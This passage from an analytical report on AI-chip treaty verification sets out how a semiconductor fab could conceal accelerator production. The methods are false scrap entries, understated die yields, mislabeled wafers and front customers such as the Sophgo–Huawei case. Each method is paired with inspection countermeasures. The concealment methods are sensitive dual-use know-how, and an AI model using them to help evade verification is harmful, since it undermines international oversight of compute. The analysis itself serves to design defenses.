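In all three versions, the five real wafers still need another 40 layers. They would have to go through the line as a small ghost lot, with the same risk of discovery on the factory floor and in the exposure counts. The operator could avoid this hidden processing by waiting until the lot has finished its last layer, then splitting it on the pretext of a final measurement and putting in the dummies.

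Reaching the smaller goal amount at five wafers per split would take 50 splits a year, or one for every 60 accelerator lots. Inspectors could easily mistake 50 splits for honest experiments. The larger amount would take 500 splits a year, or one for every six lots. Taking more wafers from each lot would require fewer splits, but each missing group would be harder to explain.

### Keeping the scrap until inspectors have seen it

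The most direct check on false scrap is to make the operator keep every discarded wafer. The reference fab scraps 49 a day, which would fill two boxes. A 12-inch wafer weighs about 128 grams, so a year's scrap would come to about 2.3 tonnes. A locked room would be enough to store it, with the inspectorate holding the only key.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which counts broken chips as working until the technical body certifies their destruction, also forbids states to destroy AI chips without oversight, and forbids anyone to salvage or resell parts of them without permission. Extending the counting rule to wafers would change what a scrap entry does. The entry would no longer remove a wafer from the accounts, but would move it from the production line to a scrap store with a balance of its own:

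> starts + opening stock in process + opening scrap store = finished wafers + certified destroyed + closing stock in process + closing scrap store

If the reference fab began with an empty store and inspectors came once a month to destroy the contents, the first year might read:

> 360,000 + 90,000 + 0 = 342,000 + 16,500 + 90,000 + 1,500

An operator that booked 2,500 good wafers as scrap and kept them would need to show 20,500 wafers, either destroyed or in the store, but would have only 18,000. The gap would equal all of the hidden production, regardless of the fab's usual scrap rate or the size of its bursts.

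If every wafer in the store ends up destroyed, inspectors also would not have to decide whether each one deserved to be scrapped, because nobody could make accelerators from a good wafer among them. Judging the scrap decisions would require detailed knowledge of the process, and the operator's engineers would win most of the arguments.

The rule needs a way to convert wafers into chips. At the fab's average of 40 working dies per wafer, the 3,800 accelerator wafers it scraps each year would count as 152,000 accelerators, about 1.5 times the larger goal amount. This greatly overstates the wafers' value, since many would be half-finished or ruined. But if the agreement capped annual production, as the draft allows, undestroyed scrap would count against the fab's quota, and the operator would have a good reason to hand it over quickly.

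Honest fabs would object to some of this. Their engineers cut up failed wafers to find out what went wrong, and they use others for experiments. The inspectorate could let engineers borrow wafers from the store, provided it still counted them in its balance and the engineers returned the remains. Customers would also worry about their designs leaking, so inspectors should examine and destroy wafers on site and take nothing away.

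### Witnessed destruction

Inspectors would need to watch the destruction of scrapped chips themselves, because a recycling company's certificate would not prove that it happened. According to a definition of scrap cited by ERAI, an organization that tracks counterfeit electronics, recyclers who receive rejected devices for their precious metals may certify that they destroyed the devices but sell them instead. A recycler under the same government as the fab would have even less reason to be honest.

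They would also need to insist that wafers be broken into fragments much smaller than a die, and an H100-size die is less than 3 centimeters across. A straight crack through the middle of a finished wafer would cross perhaps 10 to 15 of its 63 die sites and leave the others whole, and a packaging plant might be able to cut working dies from the pieces.

Wafers that shatter in a machine are harder to account for. Some of the pieces may be too small to collect, and the identification mark may be illegible. If the inspectorate accepted unidentifiable fragments for 1.4% of the reference fab's scrap, the operator could divert 250 wafers, the smaller goal amount, and report them as shattered. Weighing would help, since the fragments of 250 wafers should weigh about 32 kilograms. But weight alone cannot distinguish an accelerator wafer from a blank one, so inspectors should also check that the larger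 pieces carry the right pattern.

### Substitutes in the scrap store

If inspectors compare every wafer in the store with its scrap entry, the operator has to leave a substitute for each wafer it keeps. The substitute would need a copy of the original's identification mark and would have to look like an accelerator wafer at the stage where the original supposedly failed.

Making the 2,500 substitutes from new blanks would disturb the blank-wafer balance as much as ghost lots do. Old scrap would be a better source, because it already carries the right patterns. The reference fab discards enough accelerator wafers in eight months to supply all 2,500, so an operator that expected an agreement could save them, polish off the old marks and scribe new ones. To prevent this, the inspectorate should count and destroy the existing scrap on the first day, when it also counts the unopened boxes of blanks.

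Inspectors can test a sample of the scrap for substitutes. By the sampling formula given earlier, they would need to examine about 25 of the 20,500 wafers booked as scrap in a year for a 95% chance of picking at least one of 2,500 substitutes, or about 220 if there were 250 substitutes. Both samples are far smaller than the samples of lots needed to find the same amounts across the whole fab, because false items make up a much larger share of the scrap. Sampling only the accelerator scrap would reduce the sample sizes to about 8 and 49.

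A substitute wafer can be hard to recognize because a good copy might look right from above but lack the lower layers. Inspectors would have to cut through it or test it electrically. They could also compare it with the fab's own measurements. Fabs measure only a random sample of wafers at each machine, so each wafer has a nearly unique series of measurements, according to *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis*. Inspectors could remeasure a few features that later layers had not covered and check them against the record. A substitute would be unlikely to match unless the operator had also rewritten its measurements. This would not work for every wafer, because some have very few measurements.

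### Reconstructing lot family trees

To check split lots, the inspectorate could trace the 25 wafers that started in each lot to wherever each one ended up. At every split and merge, the same individual wafers that went in must come out. Software could check all 14,400 lots in the reference fab, so inspectors would not need to sample.

A false entry may leave a child lot that never finishes, merges or reaches the scrap store. It may also record an event that could not have happened. Two lots can merge only if they are at the same point in compatible routes and their carriers are in the same place at the same time. A split for an experiment should have a plan before it and results after it. Critical Manufacturing's software records the state and results of every experiment, so inspectors could ask about any experiment without results. Stand-alone splits might have no such record, so an agreement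 could require the operator to state a reason for each one.

This check is weak because the operator keeps the database and, with enough care, could write a false but perfectly consistent family tree. The inspectorate therefore needs to take its own readings of the marks on blanks when they arrive, on finished wafers when they leave, and on scrap before it is destroyed. If those readings agree with the stock still in process, no wafer is missing, however many times the fab split its lots. If they disagree, the tree helps inspectors find the step at which the wafer disappeared.

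Dummies with copied marks would pass even this comparison if the operator swapped them in after the last layer. They would leave the fab as finished wafers, but none of their dies would work when tested. Menon's comparison of Intel's fabs shows that companies already recognize such zero-yield wafers as a category. An agreement should treat them as scrap too, so that they go to the inspectorate's store and not to a recycler.

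## Falsified yield

An operator can also declare every wafer truthfully and lie only about the die yield, the share of dies on each wafer that work. This requires no extra blank wafers, hidden machine time or false scrap entries, so the wafer ledger would balance even if inspectors read the mark on every wafer.

The reference fab finishes 72,000 accelerator wafers a year with 40 working dies on each, or 2,880,000 in all. To keep the larger goal amount of 100,000 dies, the operator would report:

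> (2,880,000 − 100,000) / 72,000 ≈ 38.6 good dies per wafer

With 63 die sites per wafer, the reported yield would be 61.3% instead of the true 63.5%. To hide the smaller amount of 10,000 dies, the operator would misreport one die on every seventh wafer, and the reported yield would fall by only 0.2 percentage points.

### How a fab decides which dies work

At electrical test, before the wafer is cut, a tester sends signals into each die and compares the responses with the correct ones. *Hardware Metering*, a set of university lecture slides (Tehranipoor, 2018), explains that the chip's designer gives all the test signals and expected responses to the foundry, the company that manufactures the chip. The results form a test map, which shows whether each die passed and, if not, which test it failed.

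A "working" die can mean several things. Functional yield counts the dies that compute correctly, while parametric yield counts those that also meet limits on speed and power use. Companies sort dies into grades by these measurements and may decide not to sell the lowest grades. In November 2026, Intel's chief executive announced that the yield of 18A, the company's newest process in mass production, had reached 70% (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *英特尔CEO确认* (2026), points out that he did not say whether he meant functional yield, parametric yield or the share of chips Intel could sell. An operator could easily hide 2.2 percentage points of yield by switching between these definitions.

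Accelerators add another complication because they contain the same processing unit many times. The H100's die has 144 of these units, but the main version uses only 132. Nvidia can therefore sell a die with a few faulty units by permanently switching them off, and it can use dies with more faults in cheaper versions.

An operator could understate yield without forging any measurements by setting a strict limit on faulty units, reporting the dies that exceed it as rejects, and keeping them. A secret data center could still use accelerators with 120 working units. The agreement would therefore need its own definition of a good die, covering any die that can do useful AI work, whether or not a customer would accept it.

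### What yield to expect

An inspectorate might try to calculate what the yield should be. If defects land on the wafer at random and independently of one another, the share of dies that escape them all follows the Poisson model:

> Y = exp(−A·D)

Here *A* is the area of the die in square centimeters and *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter. TechSpot (2026) gives 0.1 to 0.2 as the typical range for mature processes. For the H100's die of 814 square millimeters, the lower figure gives:

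> Y = exp(−8.14 × 0.1) ≈ 44%, or 28 of 63 dies

Real defects tend to cluster. Several may hit a die that one would have ruined, which leaves more of the other dies intact than the Poisson model predicts. Murphy's model allows for this by averaging over a range of defect densities:

> Y = ((1 − exp(−A·D)) / (A·D))²

At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, it gives 47%. The Seeds model, *Y* = 1 / (1 + *A·D*), assumes that defects cluster even more. The table gives the yield under all three models for an H100-size die.

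| Defects per square centimeter | Poisson | Murphy | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 67% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 47% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 24% | 38% |
| 0.4 | 4% | 9% | 23% |

The choice of yield model can change the estimated yield by more than the operator needs to falsify it. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, the Poisson and Murphy models give yields 2.5 percentage points apart, slightly more than the operator needs to hide 100,000 dies. The gap between models is widest on a poor process. For the largest die a scanner can print, and an early figure of 0.4 defects per square centimeter for Intel's 18A, TechPowerUp got yields from 3% to 23% depending on the model.

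The reference fab's yield of 63.5% implies a defect density of about 0.056 per square centimeter in the Poisson model, which is lower than the mature range. Counting partly defective dies as good can explain this. Suppose half the die's area consists of units the designer can switch off. Only defects in the other half are then fatal, so at 0.1 defects per square centimeter the yield rises to 67%, or about 42 dies per wafer. Of these, 28 would be flawless and 14 would have some units switched off. The larger goal amount is 1.4 dies per wafer, or a tenth of the partly defective ones.

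The operator would also need to claim only about three extra fatal defects on a wafer that already has 39 to explain a drop in yield from 63.5% to 61.3% in the Poisson model.

### Variation between lots

Yield varies from wafer to wafer, and the variation can be large on a new process. *Intel CEO embraces its 18A node for external customers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes Intel's finance chief describing "a lot of volatility" on 18A, with some wafers yielding far more than others. By July, an analyst's note said that Intel had fixed the problem, according to *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026). Chipmakers rarely publish the size of this variation, so the calculation below assumes that yields typically vary by 5 percentage points between lots.

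In a single lot, a gap of 2.2 points would mean nothing. But the reference fab finishes the equivalent of 2,880 accelerator lots a year, and the variation mostly averages out:

> 5 / √2,880 ≈ 0.09 percentage points

The gap is about 24 times this standard error. Over a whole year, the operator therefore has little chance of passing it off as ordinary variation between lots, provided the inspectorate knows what the average should be.

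A statistical test on reported yields can detect a sudden drop. Its main weakness is that it cannot detect understatement that began with the first wafer, because there is no drop to find and the reported figures will rise, level off and fluctuate just as honest ones would.

### Why a new process gives the most cover

Yields improve quickly while engineers are learning a process. An Intel executive put the gain on 18A at around 7% a month in late 2025, according to Overclock3D's *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress*. If that means each month's yield is 7% higher than the previous month's, a fab would need only 16 days to go from 38.6 working dies per wafer to 40. An operator could therefore hide 3.5% of its good dies by reporting each day's true yield 16 days late, and the reported curve would look real because it would be made up of the fab's true past yields.

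This trick works only while yield is improving rapidly. A yield of 63.5% that grew by 7% a month would reach 100% in less than seven months, so growth has to slow. The operator would then have to keep reporting a yield that had leveled off below the true one, and an inspectorate could compare that figure with yields at other fabs that run the same process.

Such comparisons are least useful when a process is new, because there is no settled figure to compare with, and estimates from outside the company are no substitute. In July 2026, TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) relayed market reports that Intel's 18A process had reached a yield of 85%, four months before Intel's chief executive put it at 70%. Both figures are also hard to interpret without the die size. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, the Poisson model gives a yield of 90% for a die of 100 square millimeters and 44% for the much larger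 H100 die.

A better guide would be the history of earlier processes at the same fab. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* (2025) reports that TSMC's two-nanometer process had fewer defects than its three predecessors at the same stage of development. An inspectorate with access to defect-density curves like these could reject a declared yield that was far too low, but it would have little basis for rejecting one that was 2 points below expectations, since yield may improve more slowly on a new process than on the last even without diversion.

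New processes also arrive often enough that a fab could repeatedly report diverted chips as the losses expected early in production. TechNode (2026) reports that TSMC planned to ramp up five two-nanometer fabs in 2026. Accelerators tend to move to new processes within a few years, so an inspectorate would spend much of its time monitoring fabs whose yields had not yet stabilized.

Large dies make falsified accelerator yields even harder to detect in the early period. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, notes that Huawei shrank the processor dies in its accelerators from about 665 to 400 square millimeters, probably to get a better yield from SMIC's less mature process. At 0.2 defects per square centimeter, the Poisson model gives a yield of 26% for the larger die and 45% for the smaller. A poor reported yield on a large die is therefore weak evidence of falsification, because many honest operators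 would have poor yields too.

Serious yield problems leave traces outside the fab. When Samsung struggled with its four-nanometer process in 2022, it delayed a phone processor and sold phones with that chip in only a few markets, according to *Yield troubles at Samsung Electronics endanger big bets*, a Korean newspaper article reposted by Nenni. Samsung would not confirm the yield, which Korean media put at 20% to 30%. KED Global's *Samsung Elec. executes surprise chip executive reshuffle* (2022) reports that Samsung replaced the head of its foundry business and other executives later that year. A fab that claimed a disastrous yield but showed no such disruption would look suspicious. But a yield loss of 2.2 points would not delay a product or get anyone replaced, so a lack of such news would not show whether a claimed loss of that size was real.

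### Where the operator has to lie

The operator can lie at wafer test by marking a good die as a reject on the test map. The die is still part of the wafer, and the operator can't use it until a packaging plant cuts it out.

At the plant, workers mount the wafer on sticky film and a saw cuts it into dies. A machine picks up the dies that the test map marks as good and leaves the rest on the film. If the plant is honest, the falsely rejected dies stay there too, and the operator would have to get the film back to recover them, perhaps by saying that its engineers wanted to study the failures. If the operator controls the plant, it can load the true map into the machine and show inspectors the false one.

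Falsifying yield would be harder if an independent company designed the chips. Foundry customers often pay by the wafer and see the test results for their own chips, so a company like Nvidia would notice if working dies disappeared. The operator would need to deceive its customer or bring it into the scheme, which may not be difficult when the fab and the designer answer to the same government.

The operator can also wait until final test, after packaging, to report working chips as failures. Epoch AI explains that assembly can fail in more ways as packages hold more dies and memory stacks. Reporting 100,000 working accelerators as failed packages would add 3.5 percentage points to the reference fab's reported losses at this stage, assuming one die per accelerator. The operator would get finished accelerators and avoid a second trip through a packaging plant. But it would have to account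 for 100,000 bulky packages and the memory inside them, instead of bare dies about the size of a large postage stamp.

### Testing the rejects again

The simplest way to check a rejected die is to test it again. Even one reject that works is an anomaly, regardless of the fab's usual yield or how much it varies, because the retest compares two results for the same die.

With the larger goal amount hidden among them, the reference fab's declared rejects would number:

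> 72,000 × 63 − 2,780,000 = 1,756,000 dies

Of these, 100,000 (5.7%) would be good. If the operator spread the good ones evenly among the rejects, inspectors would need to test about 50 random rejects for a 95% chance of including at least one good one. For the smaller amount, they would need to test about 500. As with scrap, these samples are far smaller than those needed for false lots.

The operator could reduce the risk of detection by concentrating the false rejects on fewer wafers. If it falsely rejected ten dies on each of 10,000 wafers, inspectors would need to retest all the rejects on about 22 wafers, according to the sampling formula used earlier. If it did the same on 1,000 wafers to hide the smaller amount, they would need to retest about 215, which is still less than one wafer in 300.

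The timing of the sample matters more than its size. The operator should have to submit the test map before learning which wafers the inspectors will choose, and the inspectors should take those wafers before the packaging plant cuts them. Otherwise the operator could correct the map or replace the good dies with dead ones.

To retest dies, the inspectorate would need its own tester, a set of needles for each chip design, and a test program it could trust. Every test also scratches the contacts a little. The chip's designer normally writes the test program and could give inspectors a copy directly, but a dishonest designer could supply one that failed good dies, so inspectors would have to run it on dies the operator had declared good as well as on rejects. They would also need to set their own limits for speed, power and faulty units, or the retest would only repeat the operator's choice.

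### Accounting for every die site

Inspectors can avoid most disputes about what works by counting the rejects and destroying them, as they would with scrapped wafers. The accounts would start from die sites, whose number follows from the design:

> 4,536,000 die sites = 2,880,000 good dies + 1,656,000 rejects

An operator that kept 100,000 good dies would declare 1,756,000 rejects but have only 1,656,000 to hand over. The discrepancy would be the same at any yield.

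Falsified yield affects how an agreement defines the start of tracking. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts tracking at fabrication. If a die counted as a chip only after passing its test, the operator could keep a falsely rejected die without breaking the chain of custody. The rule would have to cover all 63 die sites on a wafer as soon as the wafer is finished.

Dies are easy to count on the sticky film because the machine leaves a gap where it picks up each good one. If the operator reports 38 good dies on a wafer with 63 full-size dies, the film should have 38 gaps and 25 full-size rejects. An inspectorate could count both with a camera above the machine, without recording any circuit detail. The film would then have to go straight to a locked store so that nobody could remove any good dies left on it.

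To defeat the count, the operator would need 100,000 dead dies as substitutes. Scrapped wafers are an obvious source, since the reference fab's 3,800 scrapped accelerator wafers have about 239,000 die sites. The operator couldn't use them if inspectors already lock up and destroy whole scrapped wafers. The fab could instead make extra wafers, but it would then need hidden starts or false scrap entries and would lose this pathway's main advantage.

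Engineers who wanted to study the rejects could borrow them under the same terms as scrapped wafers. Companies that sell partly defective dies might also store rejects, hoping to use them later, and those dies would have to stay in the accounts until someone used or destroyed them.

### Comparing defect maps with test maps

Fabs inspect wafers between processing steps and record where they find particles and flaws. An inspectorate could lay these defect maps over the test maps. Rejected dies should have more recorded defects than good ones, but falsely rejected dies would tend to have none.

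The comparison can't be exact, because some fatal defects are too small or too deep for inspection machines to find, and many visible ones are harmless. If recorded defects explained 60% of the reference fab's real rejects, each wafer would have about 9.2 unexplained rejects. Hiding the larger amount would raise this to 10.6, a 15% increase that might be noticeable on a mature process. Hiding the smaller amount would raise it by 1.5%, which is too little to notice.

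The pattern of failures could also expose false entries. Real failures often follow a scratch, gather near the wafer's edge or recur on wafers that shared a faulty machine, while careless false entries would be scattered at random. An informed operator would reject good dies next to real defects, where failures are expected. It could also invent defects, since it controls both maps. The comparison is therefore more useful for choosing which wafers to retest than for proving falsification by itself.

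### Chips that need a key

Hardware-security researchers have studied almost the same problem for commercial reasons. A designer can't easily tell how many chips a foundry makes from its design. Once the masks exist, extra chips are cheap to make, and a dishonest foundry could sell them secretly. Tehranipoor describes hardware metering, a group of techniques that let designers track or control their chips after fabrication.

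Passive metering gives each chip an identity. A foundry can copy a stored serial number onto extra chips, but it can't copy a fingerprint that comes from tiny random differences in the silicon. The fingerprint doesn't prevent overproduction, and it reveals it only if someone obtains an extra chip and finds that its fingerprint is missing from the designer's database. This could give an inspectorate useful evidence years later, when it examines the accelerators in a data center.

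Active metering locks each chip until it receives a key. In one scheme, EPIC, the designer adds logic gates that corrupt the chip's results unless a key sets them correctly. Each chip generates its own random identity when it first powers up, so a key for one chip won't unlock another. This stops copied chips, but Tehranipoor points out that it doesn't stop overproduction. The foundry can claim its yield is low and request more keys than it needs, and the designer has no way to check.

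Rahman, Forte and colleagues (2014), in *CSST*, trace this flaw to the order of the steps. In most schemes, the foundry has to unlock a chip before testing it, so a chip that it later reports as defective already has its key. Their solution keeps every chip locked during testing and lets only the designer read the results:

1. Each die generates a secret random number, stores it permanently and sends out an encrypted copy that only the designer can read.
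2. The die uses that number to scramble its test responses, so the foundry can't tell whether they are right.
3. The foundry sends the designer the scrambled responses for all the dies, with identification codes that include each die's position on the wafer.
4. The designer works out what a good die with that number would have produced, and tells the foundry which dies passed.
5. After packaging, the designer has the chips scramble their responses in a new way, so the packaging plant can't reuse old answers. It checks them again and issues keys only for chips that pass.

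A foundry could still make a good die appear to fail by sending the wrong response. But the designer would then issue no key and the die wouldn't work, so the foundry would gain nothing from the false yield even if no one detected it.

The main obstacle in an earlier version was speed, because the foundry had to wait for a separate test key for each die. At the reference fab, that would mean about 12,400 exchanges a day. Rahman and colleagues replaced these exchanges with one transfer for a whole batch, which would suit an inspectorate as well as a designer.

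### When the designer helps the fab

All of this assumes that the designer wants an honest count. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) states that the foundry must not know the correct key. A designer that was part of the diversion scheme could issue keys for the supposedly defective dies, and every cryptographic step would still work.

The inspectorate could hold the keys, or share control of them with the designer so that neither could unlock a chip alone. It would then have to make sure the lock was in the chip. A colluding designer could include a second way to unlock the chip, or give the fab masks for a version without the lock. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests inspectors could examine samples midway through production to check that chips have the required mechanisms, though finding a lock is easier than proving that no hidden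 bypass exists among tens of billions of transistors.

The locks may not be strong enough for this purpose. Many attacks recover the key by comparing the locked design with a working chip. A thief would find it hard to get a working chip when the product is new, but an operator that legally makes millions of unlocked accelerators could have one immediately. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* also presents an attack that recovers part of the key without a working chip. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) criticizes how researchers had evaluated such locks, which is another reason for a treaty not to rely on them yet.

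The key also has to stay under control after the chip leaves the plant. *COMA* (2019) notes that each chip's key never changes in earlier schemes, and proposes using a key that changes and isn't stored on the chip. An accelerator built this way would keep depending on whoever supplied its keys. If an inspectorate supplied them, it would have some power over chips it had lost track of, but governments might be reluctant to let an international body switch off their computers.

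The same locking technology could also defeat a retest. A locked die gives wrong responses, so it can look defective to anyone without the key. If the fab and designer worked together, they could leave 100,000 good dies locked, let them fail the inspectors' retest, and unlock them later. Destroying the rejects would stop this without inspectors having to know whether any of the dies had ever worked.

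## Mislabeled products and front customers

An operator can report its wafer counts, scrap and yields truthfully and still hide accelerators by lying about what the wafers contain or who will own them. The wafers leave through the main gate with paperwork, and their number matches the declaration.

There are three ways to pass off restricted chip production as legitimate. First, the operator can declare accelerator wafers as an ordinary product, such as phone processors. It has to falsify the device name on each lot, but the wafers still carry the accelerator's pattern, which an inspector could recognize. Second, the operator can describe the accelerators correctly and sell them to a front company that passes them to someone else. The wafers would match the declaration, so the evidence would be in ownership records, payments and the products where the chips eventually turn up. Third, a company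 or government can rename or redefine a product so that it falls outside the agreement's definition of a restricted chip, in which case every figure in the declaration may be true.

### Why the totals still add up

Suppose the reference fab declares the 2,500 wafers of the larger goal amount as phone processors. Its finished wafers would be:

| | Accelerator wafers | Other wafers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
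| True | 72,000 | 270,000 | 342,000 |
| Declared | 69,500 | 272,500 | 342,000 |

Starts, scrap and stock in process would not change either. Reading the mark on every wafer would not help, because the mark identifies the wafer, not the chips on it. The declared share of accelerators would fall from 21.1% to 20.3%, which one larger order from a phone maker could explain.

Counting chips at the packaging plant is of limited help in detecting mislabeled wafers. By the formula given earlier, a wafer has about 640 die sites for a phone processor of 100 square millimeters, and about 576 of the dies would work at a yield of 90%. The packaging plant should therefore find 1.44 million fewer phone processors than the wafer labels imply. If all the fab's other wafers carry phone processors, the fab makes about 155 million a year, so the operator could explain the shortfall by reporting a yield of 89.2%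 instead of 90%.

Selling to a front customer leaves the fab's counts accurate. If the agreement counted every accelerator regardless of the buyer, the total would include the front company's chips. The problem would arise later, when inspectors looked for the chips at the front company, which would already have passed them on.

### Sophgo's order and Huawei's chip

The best-known case of a suspected front customer involves TSMC, Huawei and Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the cryptocurrency-mining hardware maker Bitmain. US export controls have kept TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), in 2023 and 2024 Sophgo ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC as if for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. The committee takes the dollar figure from SemiAnalysis.

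The wafers carried the main processor die of the Ascend 910B, a Huawei accelerator. In October 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, opened a 910B and found a die made by TSMC. The die matched the design Sophgo had ordered. In such a teardown, the laboratory removes the package, photographs the die and cuts through it to measure its layers. Each manufacturer's process has characteristic dimensions, so the laboratory can often identify the maker even if the package does not name it.

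TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and had contacted the US Commerce Department about the matter. It stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC a report to prove this. The denial is hard to reconcile with the matching die, although a teardown can identify only a die's maker and not its seller. In January 2025 the US government put Sophgo on the Entity List.

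Estimates of the number of dies differ. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites officials who put it at more than 2 million. SemiAnalysis estimated about 2.9 million in April 2025. Six months earlier, Patel and colleagues at the same firm had written of "thousands" of wafers and called the volume relatively low.

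The two later figures can be checked roughly against the money. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 square millimeters, the size Epoch AI gives for Huawei's earlier accelerators. If TSMC charged $10,000 a wafer (an assumption), then:

> $500 million / $10,000 = 50,000 wafers
>
> 50,000 × 80 = 4 million die sites

The officials' figure implies a yield of at least 50%, and SemiAnalysis' figure implies about 72%. The Poisson model gives 51% at 0.1 defects per square centimeter. SemiAnalysis' higher figure would require cleaner wafers, cheaper wafers or the use of partly defective dies, all of which are possible. Either way, 50,000 wafers is 20 times the larger goal amount. An inspector who counted TSMC's wafers would have found none missing.

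The US investigation had not led to any publicly announced fine or settlement by early December 2026. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. In a December letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the Commerce Department for holding TSMC accountable, but its August 2026 letter still called the $1 billion penalty "potential". The December letter also reported that, a year after the first teardown, TechInsights had found TSMC components in the 910C, Huawei's next accelerator.

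In the Sophgo case, TSMC was apparently deceived, but the operator considered here would be complicit. It could help the front company write its application, ignore warning signs and tell inspectors that the customer had passed every check. The Sophgo case is evidence of how much a front customer can hide from an unwitting manufacturer, and a front customer working with a complicit one would face fewer obstacles.

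### A memory process with a new name

Patel and colleagues also describe how the process used by CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, moved outside US controls without changing. In 2022 the United States restricted equipment for making advanced memory. The limit depended on half-pitch, half the distance between neighboring repeated features on the chip. CXMT's process had a half-pitch of 18 nanometers, so the restrictions covered it.

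In 2023 the US government introduced a new way to calculate half-pitch. By that method, CXMT's process came out a nanometer or two above the limit and was no longer restricted. CXMT also renamed the process from 17 or 18.5 nanometers to 19, which Patel and colleagues say was meant to avoid any appearance of impropriety.

They hint but do not show that lobbying influenced the new calculation, noting that the American toolmaker Applied Materials had earned more than $3 billion from CXMT. In their account, the change of formula freed CXMT from the restrictions, and the new name only made the label match the result. CXMT need not have made a false statement to any regulator.

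An inspectorate could cut a sample chip and measure the half-pitch itself, but it would get the same answer as CXMT if it used the same formula. The agreement would need to specify how to measure half-pitch as well as the limit. Before anyone changed the method, the inspectorate should recalculate the half-pitch of every known process and publish a list of those the limit would no longer cover.

Process names are a poor substitute for such measurements, because a complicit foundry could describe a seven-nanometer process as an older one, and inspectors would have to measure the transistors to prove otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a US export control rule, describes a chip's process generation as "immediately verifiable by the foundry", but that helps inspectors only if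 the foundry reports it honestly.

A product can also escape a definition through a real but minor change. The October 2022 controls restricted accelerators that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. According to CSIS, US officials expected Nvidia to need years to develop a new chip for China. Instead, Nvidia blew electrical fuses on the die of its existing A100, which permanently slowed the connections but left the processing power unchanged. It sold the modified chip as the A800.

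Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, but the revised limits came only in October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China over roughly that year exceeded $9 billion, though some of the chips were not for AI. These sales were legal and Nvidia hid nothing, but under an agreement with the same gap, an operator could declare wafers as the slower version and leave the fuses on some dies intact. Counting in H100-equivalents would remove most of the incentive, because a slower connection would not reduce the chip's processing power.

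### What each check can find

| Check | Accelerator declared as an ordinary chip | Accelerator for a concealed owner | Renamed or redefined product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wafer count | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Die size and layout on finished wafers | Finds it, unless the declared product looks similar | Misses it | Can show that the chip has not changed |
| Masks compared with a registered design | Finds it, if the registration is honest | Finds it only if the design matches another company's | Can show that the chip has not changed |
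| Customer checks | May find a buyer with no use for the declared product | May find the real owner | Misses it |

### Looking at the finished wafer

Measuring the dies is the easiest way to find an accelerator declared as a phone processor. A wafer of phone processors has a grid of about 640 small rectangles, and a wafer of H100s has 63 large ones. A camera could distinguish them in one picture. The reference fab finishes about 940 wafers a day, few enough for the camera to photograph them all, so inspectors would not have to choose a sample of lots. Each picture should include the wafer's identification mark, because the operator could otherwise present the same wafer of phone processors twice.

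The operator would do better to declare the accelerators as another large chip, such as a network switch or a gaming graphics processor. Inspectors would then have to examine the layout. A die designed for high-bandwidth memory should have dense rows of tiny contacts near the edges where the memory stacks will sit, and inspectors could look for these without learning much about the circuits underneath. This check would miss the accelerator designs that keep their working memory on the processor die.

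Some dies are dual-use. Nvidia uses the same die design in the RTX 4090, a graphics card for games, and the L40S, a data center accelerator, so no measurement of a wafer could show which product its dies will become. Transistor count would not separate ordinary chips from accelerators either, since Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors and Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 80 billion.

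Some dies are dual-use, meaning they can serve in either game computers or AI accelerators. If the agreement does not count game processors, an operator can make accelerators and label them as game processors, but if it counts every dual-use die, inspectors must track millions of chips that will end up in game computers. One compromise would be to count all dual-use dies at the fab and stop tracking them once they are in a finished product that would be hard to use for AI training. The fab's ledger would then at least record how many dual-use dies were made.

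### Small dies that become one accelerator

An operator or customer can also divide an accelerator into several smaller dies and join them in one package. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes a version of this in its 2025 rule. Under US guidance at the time, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a product that exceeded the performance limits. For example, two dies with 45 billion transistors each would together have more transistors than an H100.

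Huawei's 910C similarly combines two of the processor dies used in the 910B. The bureau's remedy is to count the transistors in the final package, which the foundry can't do alone if another company packages the chips.

Smaller dies would also improve the operator's yield. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, the Poisson model gives a yield of 82% for a die of 200 square millimeters. A wafer fits about 306 of these dies, of which 251 would work, enough for 62 accelerators with four dies each. Ignoring packaging losses and the area needed to connect the dies, 10,000 accelerators would take about 160 wafers instead of 250.

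Inspectors at the fab would therefore need a rule that does not depend on the size of a single die. They could require the operator to declare which dies are designed to connect to others, and check the die edges for the necessary contacts. They could also count all such dies by total silicon area until someone packages them. Many ordinary processors now combine several dies too, so finding these contacts would be a reason to track a die but would not prove that it belongs in an accelerator.

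### Comparing masks with a registered design

The exposure counter described earlier is useful only if inspectors know which product each mask belongs to. To establish this, designers could register each product before production and leave its design file in locked storage at the fab. Mask makers already compare new masks with design files to find defects. Inspectors could supervise this comparison, then record the mask's identification code.

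Inspectors could check just two or three of the 100 masks in a set against the registered design, picking them at random after the operator had delivered the full set. If the operator had registered a phone processor but ordered accelerator masks, almost any mask would expose the substitution. Inspectors would need to repeat the check whenever the designer replaced a mask to fix a fault.

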